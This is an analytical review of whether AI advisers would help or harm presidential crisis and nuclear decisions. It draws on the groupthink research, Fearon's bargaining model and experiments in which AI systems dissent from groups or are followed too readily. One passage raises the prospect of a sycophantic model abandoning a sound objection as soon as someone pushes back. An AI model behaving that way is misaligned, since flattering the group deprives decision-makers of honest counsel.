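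The experts immediately asked why the assistant was making its recommendations and wanted to compare them with the views of the human experts in the room. The assistant's advice became one more opinion that the group had to decide whether to trust. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down, although defence officials usually promote it as a way to speed them up.

They thought AI could either reduce or worsen groupthink. An assistant could question leaders' assumptions, argue against their preferred strategy and check whether they had considered the main alternatives. It might also weaken anchoring, the tendency to fixate on the first option presented. But if officials trusted the system too much, they might all adopt its view. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. An analyst might hesitate to contradict such an adviser, especially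 when time was short, and the AI could end up running the meeting even though a human formally made the decision.

Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that officials' training and earlier experience with the system could determine which of these happens. They also worry that an adviser would strengthen the agency that built it, and that Americans might misread an adversary that had handed decisions to a machine.

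A workshop like this is good for finding problems that a system's designers have overlooked, but it can't show how often those problems would occur. The assistant was imaginary, so it couldn't persuade the experts with a good argument or mislead them with a bad one. The experts had no president to please, and Chivvis and Kavanagh report no comparison with a group that worked without AI. The fear of convergence came from what people at the workshop imagined might happen. The experts questioned the assistant, which is mild evidence against that fear, but experts who have come to discuss AI are probably more inclined to question it than tired officials would be.

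The claim that everything depends on the users also risks fitting any result. If an adviser helps, proponents can say its users were well prepared, and if it does harm, they can say the users weren't. To avoid this, they have to specify in advance which preparation matters. Researchers could then give the same AI adviser to trained and untrained staffs, and repeat the exercise with a better model. If the better model improved decisions much more than the training did, the tool would matter more than proponents claim.

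### Making officials challenge the machine

One proposal is for governments to build a "challenge function" into their institutions, so that staff question machine advice routinely and not only when somebody is suspicious. Staff would treat an AI's output like another analyst's work. A dedicated group, called a red team, would look for weaknesses in plans and assessments, and a written record would show who had used AI at each stage. Leaders could also get a short expert briefing just before any meeting where they would rely heavily on AI-assisted intelligence.

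Britain already has some ways to challenge official plans and assumptions. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised the government's flawed intelligence, the Ministry of Defence responded in 2018 with a handbook on how to make a "reasonable challenge" to a plan. In 2022 the ministry set up an office that uses red teams and war games to test assumptions. An American intelligence research agency is developing an AI system to find weaknesses in analysts' reports and suggest evidence they have missed. Officials could use a similar system to challenge advice from another AI.

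None of these measures is certain to work. Analysts who have taken a course on AI may become too confident that they can spot its errors. A red team needs enough independence to disagree and support from senior officials to be heard. McCone's objection failed in September 1962 despite a long review process, and another stage of review might have changed nothing. A rule requiring the drafters to respond to his objection by testing their assumption about Khrushchev would have had a better chance of making a difference.

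Challenging an assessment can also make it worse. In 1976 the CIA allowed a group of outside experts, Team B, to dispute its assessment of Soviet military power. The agency revised its estimates afterwards, but much of what Team B had claimed about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced an alternative to the CIA's intelligence, and the office's head defended the practice as healthy criticism. Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support a policy the administration had already chosen. A government could similarly ask an AI adviser to challenge only the assessments that officials disliked.

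American institutions do not seem ready to use AI advisers well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The participants listed advice to the president among the possible uses of AI and thought that using it to support decisions could carry extreme risks. They observed that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers know too little about nuclear operations and crisis decisions to anticipate how their systems might behave.

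A Pentagon strategy announced in January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarises CNN's reporting. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. A challenge function designed for one office might therefore miss a mistake that began in another.

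An institution can also lose a correct warning for reasons unrelated to AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation into an American missile strike on an Iranian school, which killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found two central failures: someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not communicate with one another. This was a targeting error, not a failure in a president's deliberations, but it supports the view that institutions matter. The tool can matter too, since software that brought the note to the right person's attention might have prevented the strike.

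Lessons from Washington may not apply elsewhere. Lin (2025) argues that assessing AI's risks and benefits in nuclear command requires considering a country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements and doctrine. Challenging leaders' assumptions takes time, and a government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may not think it has enough time to do so.

### Why unbiased leaders can still misjudge

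Even a government with excellent institutions and unbiased leaders could misjudge an adversary that was trying to deceive it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, because war is costly and risky. He then asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to find it.

In a simple example, two states dispute something worth 100 points to each. They have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. On average, then, war is worth 40 points to each state, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

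Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states might fight. One is that each state has private information about its military capabilities and willingness to fight, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. The other is that a state may be unable to credibly promise to keep a settlement.

To see how private information can lead to war, suppose a leader makes a single final offer to a rival without knowing whether the rival is resolute or reluctant. War would cost a resolute rival 10 points and a reluctant one 40. A resolute rival will accept no less than 40 points, while a reluctant one will settle for 10. The leader can offer 40, which either rival would accept, and keep 60. Or the leader can offer 10, which would leave 90 if the rival is reluctant but lead to a war worth only 40 to the leader if the rival is resolute.

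If the leader correctly believes that the two kinds of rival are equally likely, the low offer is worth 65 points on average, compared with 60 for the generous one. A leader who wants the most points will therefore make the low offer and accept a 50% chance of war, without any wishful thinking or mirror-imaging. A resolute rival can't prove its resolve by announcing it, because a reluctant rival would say the same thing to get 40 points instead of 10.

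States also hide what they can do. In September 1962 the Soviet government publicly denied any need to base missiles in Cuba while it was secretly shipping them there. An AI adviser that had read every Soviet statement would have had this misleading denial among its evidence.

An AI adviser could still help under Fearon's argument. Suppose it correctly identifies the rival's type 80% of the time, and the leader makes the low offer only when the AI reports that the rival is reluctant. The chance of war falls from 50% to 10%. But a reluctant rival that knows about the AI has a reason to mislead it, perhaps by moving troops or planting false messages. If the rival could make the AI's reports no better than chance, the risk of war would return to 50%. The most useful evidence would be behaviour that is hard for a reluctant state to imitate.

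Better information can even make war more likely. Suppose the leader starts out believing, again correctly, that there is a 70% chance the rival is resolute. Without an adviser, the leader makes the generous offer and there is no war. The table shows what would happen in 100 such crises if the leader had the same AI.

| | AI reports "resolute" | AI reports "reluctant" |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is resolute (70 crises) | 56: generous offer, peace | 14: low offer, war |
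| Rival is reluctant (30 crises) | 6: generous offer, peace | 24: low offer, peace |

The leader gains from using the AI, since the low offer is worth about 72 points on average when the AI reports reluctance. But the chance of war rises from zero to 14%, because uncertainty had kept the leader cautious.

The numbers are invented, and real leaders can make more than one offer. A nuclear war would also do far more than 10 points of damage, which makes gambling less attractive. In the case with even odds, a leader who expected war to do more than 20 points of damage would make the generous offer without any advice. Fearon's mechanism therefore seems more likely to explain how states stumble into a limited clash that could escalate than why a leader would knowingly choose a nuclear war.

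An AI adviser can do less to assure leaders that a promise will be kept. In October 1962 Khrushchev had to consider whether the United States would keep its promise not to invade Cuba once the missiles were gone. Even if he had understood Kennedy's intentions perfectly, he could not have known what a later president would do. An AI might suggest terms that are easier to verify or harder to break, but it could not remove a future government's temptation to break them.

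### Would leaders listen to an AI at all?

In AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer, an author and strategist who studies future warfare, argues that the whole dispute overlooks politics. He thinks a leader is very unlikely to consult an AI about a nuclear strike, let alone hand over the decision, because political leaders have great confidence in their own judgment. He thinks they would not defer to a machine even on a Supreme Court nomination. He also expects voters to punish any leader who deferred to one on nuclear weapons, noting that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time.

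Singer thinks authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The study covered only published requests, so it would have missed a secret project.

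Singer's evidence gives good reason to doubt that leaders would obey an AI, but much weaker reason to doubt that they would consult one. Leaders often hear advice they don't intend to follow, and a person who usually distrusts AI can still want its opinion in an emergency. One reader replied to Singer that a president would surely consult an adviser that knew more than any human and was uncannily good at predicting events, at least as one voice among many.

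Leaders may be motivated by a wish to avoid responsibility as well as by self-confidence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that people who mistake a model's fluent answers for real deliberation may be tempted to shift responsibility for a terrible choice onto the model. A leader who would never admit to following a machine might still welcome advice from one that supported an unpopular decision.

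Leaders may also rely on AI without consulting it. Erskine and Miller point out that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war by helping to collect and analyze intelligence. The false report about the Chinese ship is an example. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), also based on CNN's reporting, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air before officials discovered that a chatbot had helped produce the report. Until then, they had been relying on AI without knowing it.

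Nothing in this account suggests that the report influenced a president, and a claim about a ship's cargo is easier to check than a claim about an adversary's intentions. But a president's staff also condenses many reports into a few pages, and someone reading them may be unable to tell where AI was involved. Singer's argument doesn't cover this case, because it is about what leaders would knowingly do.

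Rules could require staff to disclose their use of AI, but the Pentagon may not even have standing guidance on the broader question of whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that as far as his organisation could tell, no such guidance existed.

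## Whether groupthink causes bad crisis decisions

Advocates hope that AI advisers will protect leaders from groupthink. That would improve crisis decisions only if groupthink contributes to bad ones, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Textbooks often present groupthink as established fact, but Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, compares it to a legendary beast that people blame for everything from dead livestock to failed crops.

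### Janis's model

Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971, expanded it into a book the next year and revised the book in 1982. In *Group think*, he describes studying hundreds of documents about the meetings and private conversations that led to policy disasters. He wanted to know how the members of a group affected one another, and thought it was not enough to look at each leader's passing emotions and lasting prejudices.

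*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's finished model of groupthink as a causal chain before criticising it. The chain begins with cohesion, the members' attachment to the group. Janis thought that groupthink required at least moderate cohesion, but that cohesion alone was not enough to cause it. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favoured option, it has no methodical procedure for making decisions, or its members share a background and ideology. It also becomes more likely under stress, when members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or when a recent failure has shaken their confidence.

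These conditions make members strive for agreement, and Janis listed eight symptoms of this. Members feel invulnerable and take their own morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their own doubts quiet and believe the group is unanimous when it isn't. Some act as self-appointed "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information.

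The symptoms then produce seven defects in the decision. The group considers too few options and too few objectives. It doesn't re-examine its preferred option or the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, interprets what it finds selectively and makes no contingency plans. Janis expected decisions made this way to fail more often, though not always.

Janis drew his model of groupthink mainly from American decisions that ended badly, including the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He also contrasted two cases involving Cuba. In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers allowed CIA-trained Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's forces defeated them within days. In October 1962 Kennedy and many of the same advisers handled the missile crisis, which Janis treated as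 an exemplary case of careful decision-making. Since the people had hardly changed, the way they worked together might explain the difference. But Kennedy was also more experienced by then, and he had seen confident advice lead to a disaster.

The missile crisis is also an imperfect example of a group avoiding groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a research review by Esser (1998), describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who split the crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group first agreed that it needed a tough military response, and McCauley classed this quick agreement as groupthink. The group then carefully considered what form the response should take, so the same people apparently showed groupthink and overcame it within a week.

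### Bad procedure and bad outcomes

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested whether defective procedures were associated with bad outcomes. They scored presidential decision-making in 19 crises for the seven defects, and outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises handled with more defects tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict. This is a reason to improve procedure, but it isn't evidence that groupthink caused the defects, because a divided or disorganised group can also overlook options and fail to plan for trouble.

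*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises. It argued that new evidence made the sources used by Herek and colleagues look incomplete, and it questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good decision process. One doubtful case would not invalidate a pattern across 19, but if the sources were inadequate for the best documented crisis, they may have been worse for the others.

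*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow 2002), a later study of different cases, coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 using case-study materials and based its outcome scores on a survey of 21 foreign policy experts. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to outcomes for national interests and the level of conflict. Stress and shortage of time mattered very little. This reduces the worry about the earlier result, that a difficult crisis might cause both a hurried procedure and a bad outcome. It doesn't remove the worry, because a crisis can be difficult in other ways, such as when an adversary is determined to fight.

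Hindsight could distort both studies. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad. Historians know how each crisis ended, so they may describe the same meeting as decisive if the policy worked and closed-minded if it didn't. A researcher who codes the meetings from their books will then find a link between process and outcome that comes partly from the historians' hindsight. Also, none of these crises ended in nuclear war, so the studies can only link poor procedure to lesser harms.

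### Cohesion matters less than Janis thought

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the earlier links in 1979 by analysing public statements by the main decision-makers in five of Janis's cases. Aldag and Fuller report that leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply than leaders in the other cases and spoke more positively about the United States and its allies. They did not speak more negatively about the Communist states, although the theory predicted they would. Of the three predictions, this one bears most directly on misperception of an adversary. Tetlock thought public statements might be too crude a measure to detect the difference. That is a fair objection, but it also weakens the two results that matched the predictions. A president who has decided to fight will probably describe the issue simply in public, even if the advisers argued carefully in private.

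In 1992, Tetlock and four colleagues used a better method in what Esser considers the most rigorous study of historical cases. They used a Q-sort, in which a researcher ranks a fixed set of descriptions by how well each fits a group. They did this for ten cases, from the viewpoint of people who had written about them, and compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful deliberation. The results matched Janis's labels for his seven main cases. The method did not label every failure as groupthink. It gave that label to the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany, but not to the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980.

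The same study tested Janis's causal chain statistically. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the striving for agreement, which strongly predicted the symptoms of groupthink, and those symptoms predicted defective decisions. Cohesion and a stressful situation had only weak links to the striving for agreement. Ten cases are very few for testing a chain with so many parts, but other comparisons point the same way. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, built on the study of 19 crises and found that information-processing errors were associated with a lack of impartial leadership, a lack of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure for uniformity. The errors were not associated with a recent failure or with similarity among members.

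Experimenters have had particular difficulty confirming Janis's prediction about cohesion. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies, most of which had small groups solve an invented problem. To vary cohesion, experimenters compared friends with strangers, told members that their personalities matched, or offered a prize to the best group. Of the seven studies that varied cohesion, two found no effect and four found weak or mixed support for Janis. In the seventh, by Carrie Leana, the less cohesive groups held back more information, the opposite of what Janis predicted. A separate statistical summary of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion based on members liking one another showed signs of harming decisions in large groups.

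One explanation is that people who know each other well find it safer to disagree. Aldag argues that members of mature groups are secure enough in their roles to challenge one another. Kennedy had been president for less than three months when the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, so his advisers may have been too new to one another to argue freely.

The results on leadership style are more consistent. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, trained leaders either encouraged open discussion or pressed for their own solution and a unanimous decision. The groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Leana found that groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, although members privately agreed with it less. The table summarises the evidence on each of Janis's main conditions.

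| Janis's condition | Comparisons of historical cases | Laboratory experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive group | Weak link or none | No consistent effect |
| Leader who pushes a favoured option | Clear link | Less information shared and usually fewer options discussed |
| No methodical procedure | Clear link | Less disagreement or poorer decisions in three studies, no effect in a fourth |
| Group cut off from outsiders | One of the best predictors in McCauley's reanalysis | One study, with mixed results |
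| Members who are alike | Conflicting results | No direct test |
| Stress and time pressure | Little or no link | Threat led to poorer decisions in one series of experiments |

Even the results for leaders leave open whether decisions get worse. Aldag and Fuller point out that a leader who cuts off discussion will, almost by definition, leave the group with fewer options. Of the four experiments that Esser counts as supporting Janis on leadership, three did not measure the quality of decisions. The fourth did, but Esser lists no effect of leadership on it. The experiments therefore show that a dominant leader reduces discussion, but the evidence that decisions get worse comes mostly from the historical comparisons.

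### Rereading the Bay of Pigs

Aldag and Fuller object most strongly to the way Janis and his followers chose their cases. They often started with a disaster and looked for symptoms of groupthink in the group that caused it. Suppose 16 of 20 failed decisions came from groups whose members kept their doubts quiet. If the same was true of 16 of 20 successful decisions, the pattern wouldn't show that silence caused the failures. A group also has to agree at some point to decide anything, and agreement does no harm when the majority is right.

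This objection is more damaging to Janis's original argument than to the later comparisons, which covered crises with better and worse outcomes. But Janis's account of the individual disasters may be wrong too. Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations at Stanford University, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that were available by the late 1990s but that Janis had not seen. He concluded that Janis had overstated how much the advisers' wish to preserve the group mattered. In Kramer's account, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and both wanted to avoid damage to their reputations and losses they considered unacceptable.

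Gleijeses (1995), after studying the documents and interviewing participants, offered another explanation, that the CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed the other understood the Bay of Pigs plan in the same way. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) places more of the blame on the group itself and suggests that a "runaway norm" led members to escalate.

These explanations call for different remedies. If Kennedy went ahead because cancelling the landing would have hurt him politically, an AI adviser that listed the plan's military flaws might have changed nothing. If two agencies misunderstood each other, staff could have used a model to compare what each expected to happen if the landing faltered. If the advisers had doubts but kept quiet, an objection from any source might have encouraged them to speak. The explanations can also overlap, since advisers who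 sense what a president needs politically may stop raising objections. The political scientist Paul 't Hart, whose work Esser also reviews, used the term "anticipatory compliance" for a similar pattern in the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's staff did what they thought he wanted.

### Defending a looser version

Janis insisted that a diagnosis of groupthink required nearly all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects. The model does poorly by that standard. Aldag describes an experiment from 2000 in which the management scholar Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions on people role-playing a decision. Two came out as predicted, and seven came out significantly the other way. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests at the usual threshold, so it is unlikely to explain seven reversals.

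Defenders reply that groupthink is more like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognise without finding every symptom. Esser adds that some symptoms can't appear in every situation. For example, a group without an opponent has nobody to stereotype. He also reports the argument that most experiments on cohesion failed because the participants never came to see themselves as a group. Students who have just met in a laboratory are a poor substitute for a president's close advisers, but this defence also means the experiments can't count as support for Janis.

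In 2005 the social psychologist Robert Baron offered a more radical defence, arguing that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis believed (cited in Rose, 2011, *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*). On this account the symptoms are common even without Janis's conditions, which would explain the failure to tie them to cohesion or stress. Baron's argument preserves the claim that groupthink occurs but gives up much of Janis's theory. If self-censorship and pressure on dissenters occur in most groups, they also occur in groups that decide well, so spotting them would not help a president's staff much in judging whether a particular decision is bad.

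New tests are rare. Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of research had, if anything, become more obvious. In *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, Keller, Yang and James (2022) studied presidential leadership and crisis outcomes, and mentioned group dynamics as only one kind of explanation, alongside bureaucratic politics, personality and cognitive bias.

Groups can also fail by disagreeing too much. In *The Polythink Syndrome*, Mintz and Wayne place groupthink at one end of a scale and "polythink", in which a group is completely fragmented, at the other. They illustrate groupthink with Pearl Harbor and polythink with the attacks of September 11, 2001. An AI adviser that always objects would be a poor remedy for polythink, because it would add another view to a group that already can't agree on what to do. Staff could ask it to find common ground instead, but they would first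 have to work out which problem they had, and a tense meeting in which three people argue and ten say nothing could look like either.

### What an AI adviser could usefully treat

Three of the problems that people call groupthink have enough support to be worth treating, and none of them requires Janis's full model.

The evidence is most consistent for the influence of a dominant leader, but AI may be the least necessary remedy for it. Janis advised leaders not to state their preference at the start and to invite outside experts to challenge the group. He also advised groups to split into subgroups occasionally and to meet again after provisionally agreeing. When a rival was involved, he wanted them to spend time on alternative explanations of its intentions, which is much of what Holmes and Wheeler want AI to help with. A president who won't take these steps may not welcome objections from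 a machine either. Reducing a leader's influence can also backfire. The CIA's analysts would have produced a more accurate estimate in September 1962 if they had deferred to McCone.

People in groups also often fail to share what only they know. Suppose three officials all know the same two signs that an adversary is bluffing, and each also knows a different sign that it is preparing to attack. Each official sees more signs of a bluff, but together they have three signs of an attack and two of a bluff. They will discover this only if all of them speak up. In three of the experiments that Esser reviewed, researchers gave each member some facts that the others lacked, and the amount of information the groups shared depended on their leaders or their cohesion. An AI adviser that could read all three officials' papers would not depend on their willingness to talk. But secrecy rules might keep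 it from seeing those papers, just as they keep officials from seeing one another's.

Conformity is the best established of the three. Aldag rejects Janis's model but accepts Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave way to a group even when the facts were obvious. The effect of an AI adviser's objection would depend on whether members privately disagreed. McCauley found signs that they did in two of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. In those two, an objection might have led members to voice doubts they already had. In the other four, members had come to believe in the decision, so an AI adviser would have had to change their minds.

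## How groups respond when an AI disagrees or recommends

An AI adviser can't help a group that ignores its objections, and it can do harm if the group follows its recommendations too readily. Experiments, mostly with students and online volunteers, have found both responses. They build on older studies of how groups treat human dissenters and how they handle information that only one member has.

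### What only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight strengths, and the other two had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. Other groups received the same information divided among their members, so that each member saw only two of the best candidate's strengths but all of his weaknesses. These groups could have pieced together all the information by talking, but only 18% of them chose him.

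The researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information, but the warning was not enough to solve the problem. Discussion mainly strengthened the preferences that members of these groups already had. Afterward, they remembered more of the winning candidate's strengths than before, although most had read about those strengths at the start.

Real disagreement helps, even when nobody starts with the right answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose among four job candidates, again with the information divided among the members. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, only 7% of the groups chose the best one. When the members favoured different candidates but were all wrong, 26% did. That rose to 62% when one of the disagreeing members favoured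 the best candidate at the start.

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and they shared more of the information they had. Even a mistaken objection can therefore help if it keeps people talking long enough to learn what their colleagues know. This is encouraging for AI advisers, since their objections will often be mistaken. Eleven extra minutes matter little in a crisis that lasts for days, but they could be most of the time available during a missile warning.

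### Why an assigned objection does less

The dissenters in that experiment believed what they were saying. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one experiment in which participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The participants all favoured a low award. The other group members' messages were scripted, and in some groups one of these members argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

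People who heard a sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides of the case, while people who heard the same arguments from a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held.

A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when participants know that the advocate believes the assigned argument. It made no difference. Participants produced more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, only when they faced a dissenter who had not been assigned the role.

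The pattern appears among employees and managers as well as students. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real differences of opinion did more to prevent this than assigning a devil's advocate did.

A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissent at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Nemeth's second experiment counted and rated solutions but did not measure whether groups made the right decision. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the improvement in devil's advocate studies might come from the more orderly procedure rather than the dissent.

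An AI adviser that staff have told to object to every plan is much closer to a devil's advocate than to an authentic dissenter. Everyone knows it would have argued against any plan, so they learn nothing from the fact that it objects to this one. An official who risks a career by objecting also gives colleagues a reason to take the objection seriously, which an AI can't do because it has no career to lose.

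Staff could bring an AI closer to authentic dissent by getting its assessment before showing it the group's, and having it object only when the two differ. Its objections would then carry some information, because it would sometimes agree. Members could also try to change its assessment with evidence. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't argue with someone who is only pretending. A sycophantic model, though, might drop a sound objection as soon as anyone pushed back.

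The interview also suggests how even a scripted objection could help. A majority's power depends on unanimity, so one challenge can free others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. An AI could break that unanimity without persuading anyone, as long as people treat it as a participant in the discussion.

### What happened when an AI objected

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested AI objections in groups with a hierarchy. They put 96 Korean volunteers into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed by text chat which employee to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus.

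Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a language model posted a gentle counterargument, usually phrased as a question, after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected it to protect juniors who were afraid to disagree openly.

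When the AI gave simple counterarguments, juniors rated their experience of the discussion at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 without AI. Some participants described a more open atmosphere. One junior felt less conspicuous because the AI was dissenting too, which fits the idea that an AI can break a majority's unanimity.

The private channel backfired. Juniors who had it rated their experience at only 2.9. Their psychological safety, or sense that they could speak up without suffering for it, averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 without AI. Lee and colleagues report that the channel increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before. Their messages were longer, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

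Interviews suggested why it backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored an argument the AI had produced, but knew whose argument it was when they ignored one the junior had sent. Seniors also complained that the AI changed its position as the group's consensus shifted, which made it less credible. Human dissenters persuade partly by persisting, so an AI adviser may need to hold its position until someone gives it a reason to change.

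The groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. None of the options was objectively right, so this isn't necessarily a failure. It also means the experiment can show that AI objections changed how juniors felt, but not that the objections improved decisions.

Two earlier papers from the same team add little. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction. Its 12 groups are probably among the same 24, since the juniors' average safety score with the AI and the spread of their scores are identical to those in the later paper. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the private channel without testing it on anyone.

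Satisfaction may even be a misleading guide to whether an AI is helping. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A predictive AI gave each group a recommendation. It was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for one kind of defendant that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data. A second AI, an early language model, then played devil's advocate against either the recommendation or the majority of the group.

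The language model had no significant effect when it challenged the majority's view, although a current model might argue more persuasively. When it challenged the predictive AI's recommendation and answered the members' replies, the groups became better at judging when to rely on that AI. People in these groups made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A president's staff might therefore reject the most helpful AI adviser if they chose one by how well their meetings seemed to go.

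The best evidence that an AI can improve a group's decisions comes from a task much like Stasser and Titus's. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat and decided when to step in. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. The researchers did not tell it which candidate was best.

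Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) made the right decision. With it, 57% did, whether it addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. When it addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one of them knew, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

This result supports AI advisers in general more than it supports AI objections, because most participants received both a summary and a devil's advocate message, and the improvement could have come from either. A group's decision also counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a group with two right votes failed. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and some of the improvement may have come from winning over a last holdout. Greater unanimity is useful when the group is right, but it could be harmful in a crisis if the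 holdout is the one who has read the adversary correctly.

Even with help, 43% of the groups failed. In both of the older experiments, groups did far better when every member had all the information. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests a president might gain more from letting advisers read one another's reports, where secrecy rules allow it, than from adding an AI to the meeting.

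A written list of questions might also provide some of the benefits of an AI. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students work alone to review their plans for a city website in one of three ways. Some used an AI that raised hostile objections on behalf of residents and officials, some followed written instructions for thinking up such objections themselves, and the rest simply reflected. Both the AI and the written instructions led students to reconsider and improve their plans more than reflection did. Compared with the written instructions, the AI mainly led students to generate and discard more ideas.

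In each of these experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to challenge people, so the results don't show whether an AI would have more influence if it objected only when its own assessment differed from the group's.

### When people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

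This matters for leaders because many will have used a chatbot without learning much about how it fails. But the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI and could not assign it at random. People who know a lot about AI may be more careful for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that a training course would make officials equally careful.

People also defer to machines when deciding whether to kill. The cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers judged whether images showed enemy fighters or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The images were hard to identify, so it was reasonable to want a second opinion,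 but the volunteers gave the robot's random answers far more weight than they deserved.

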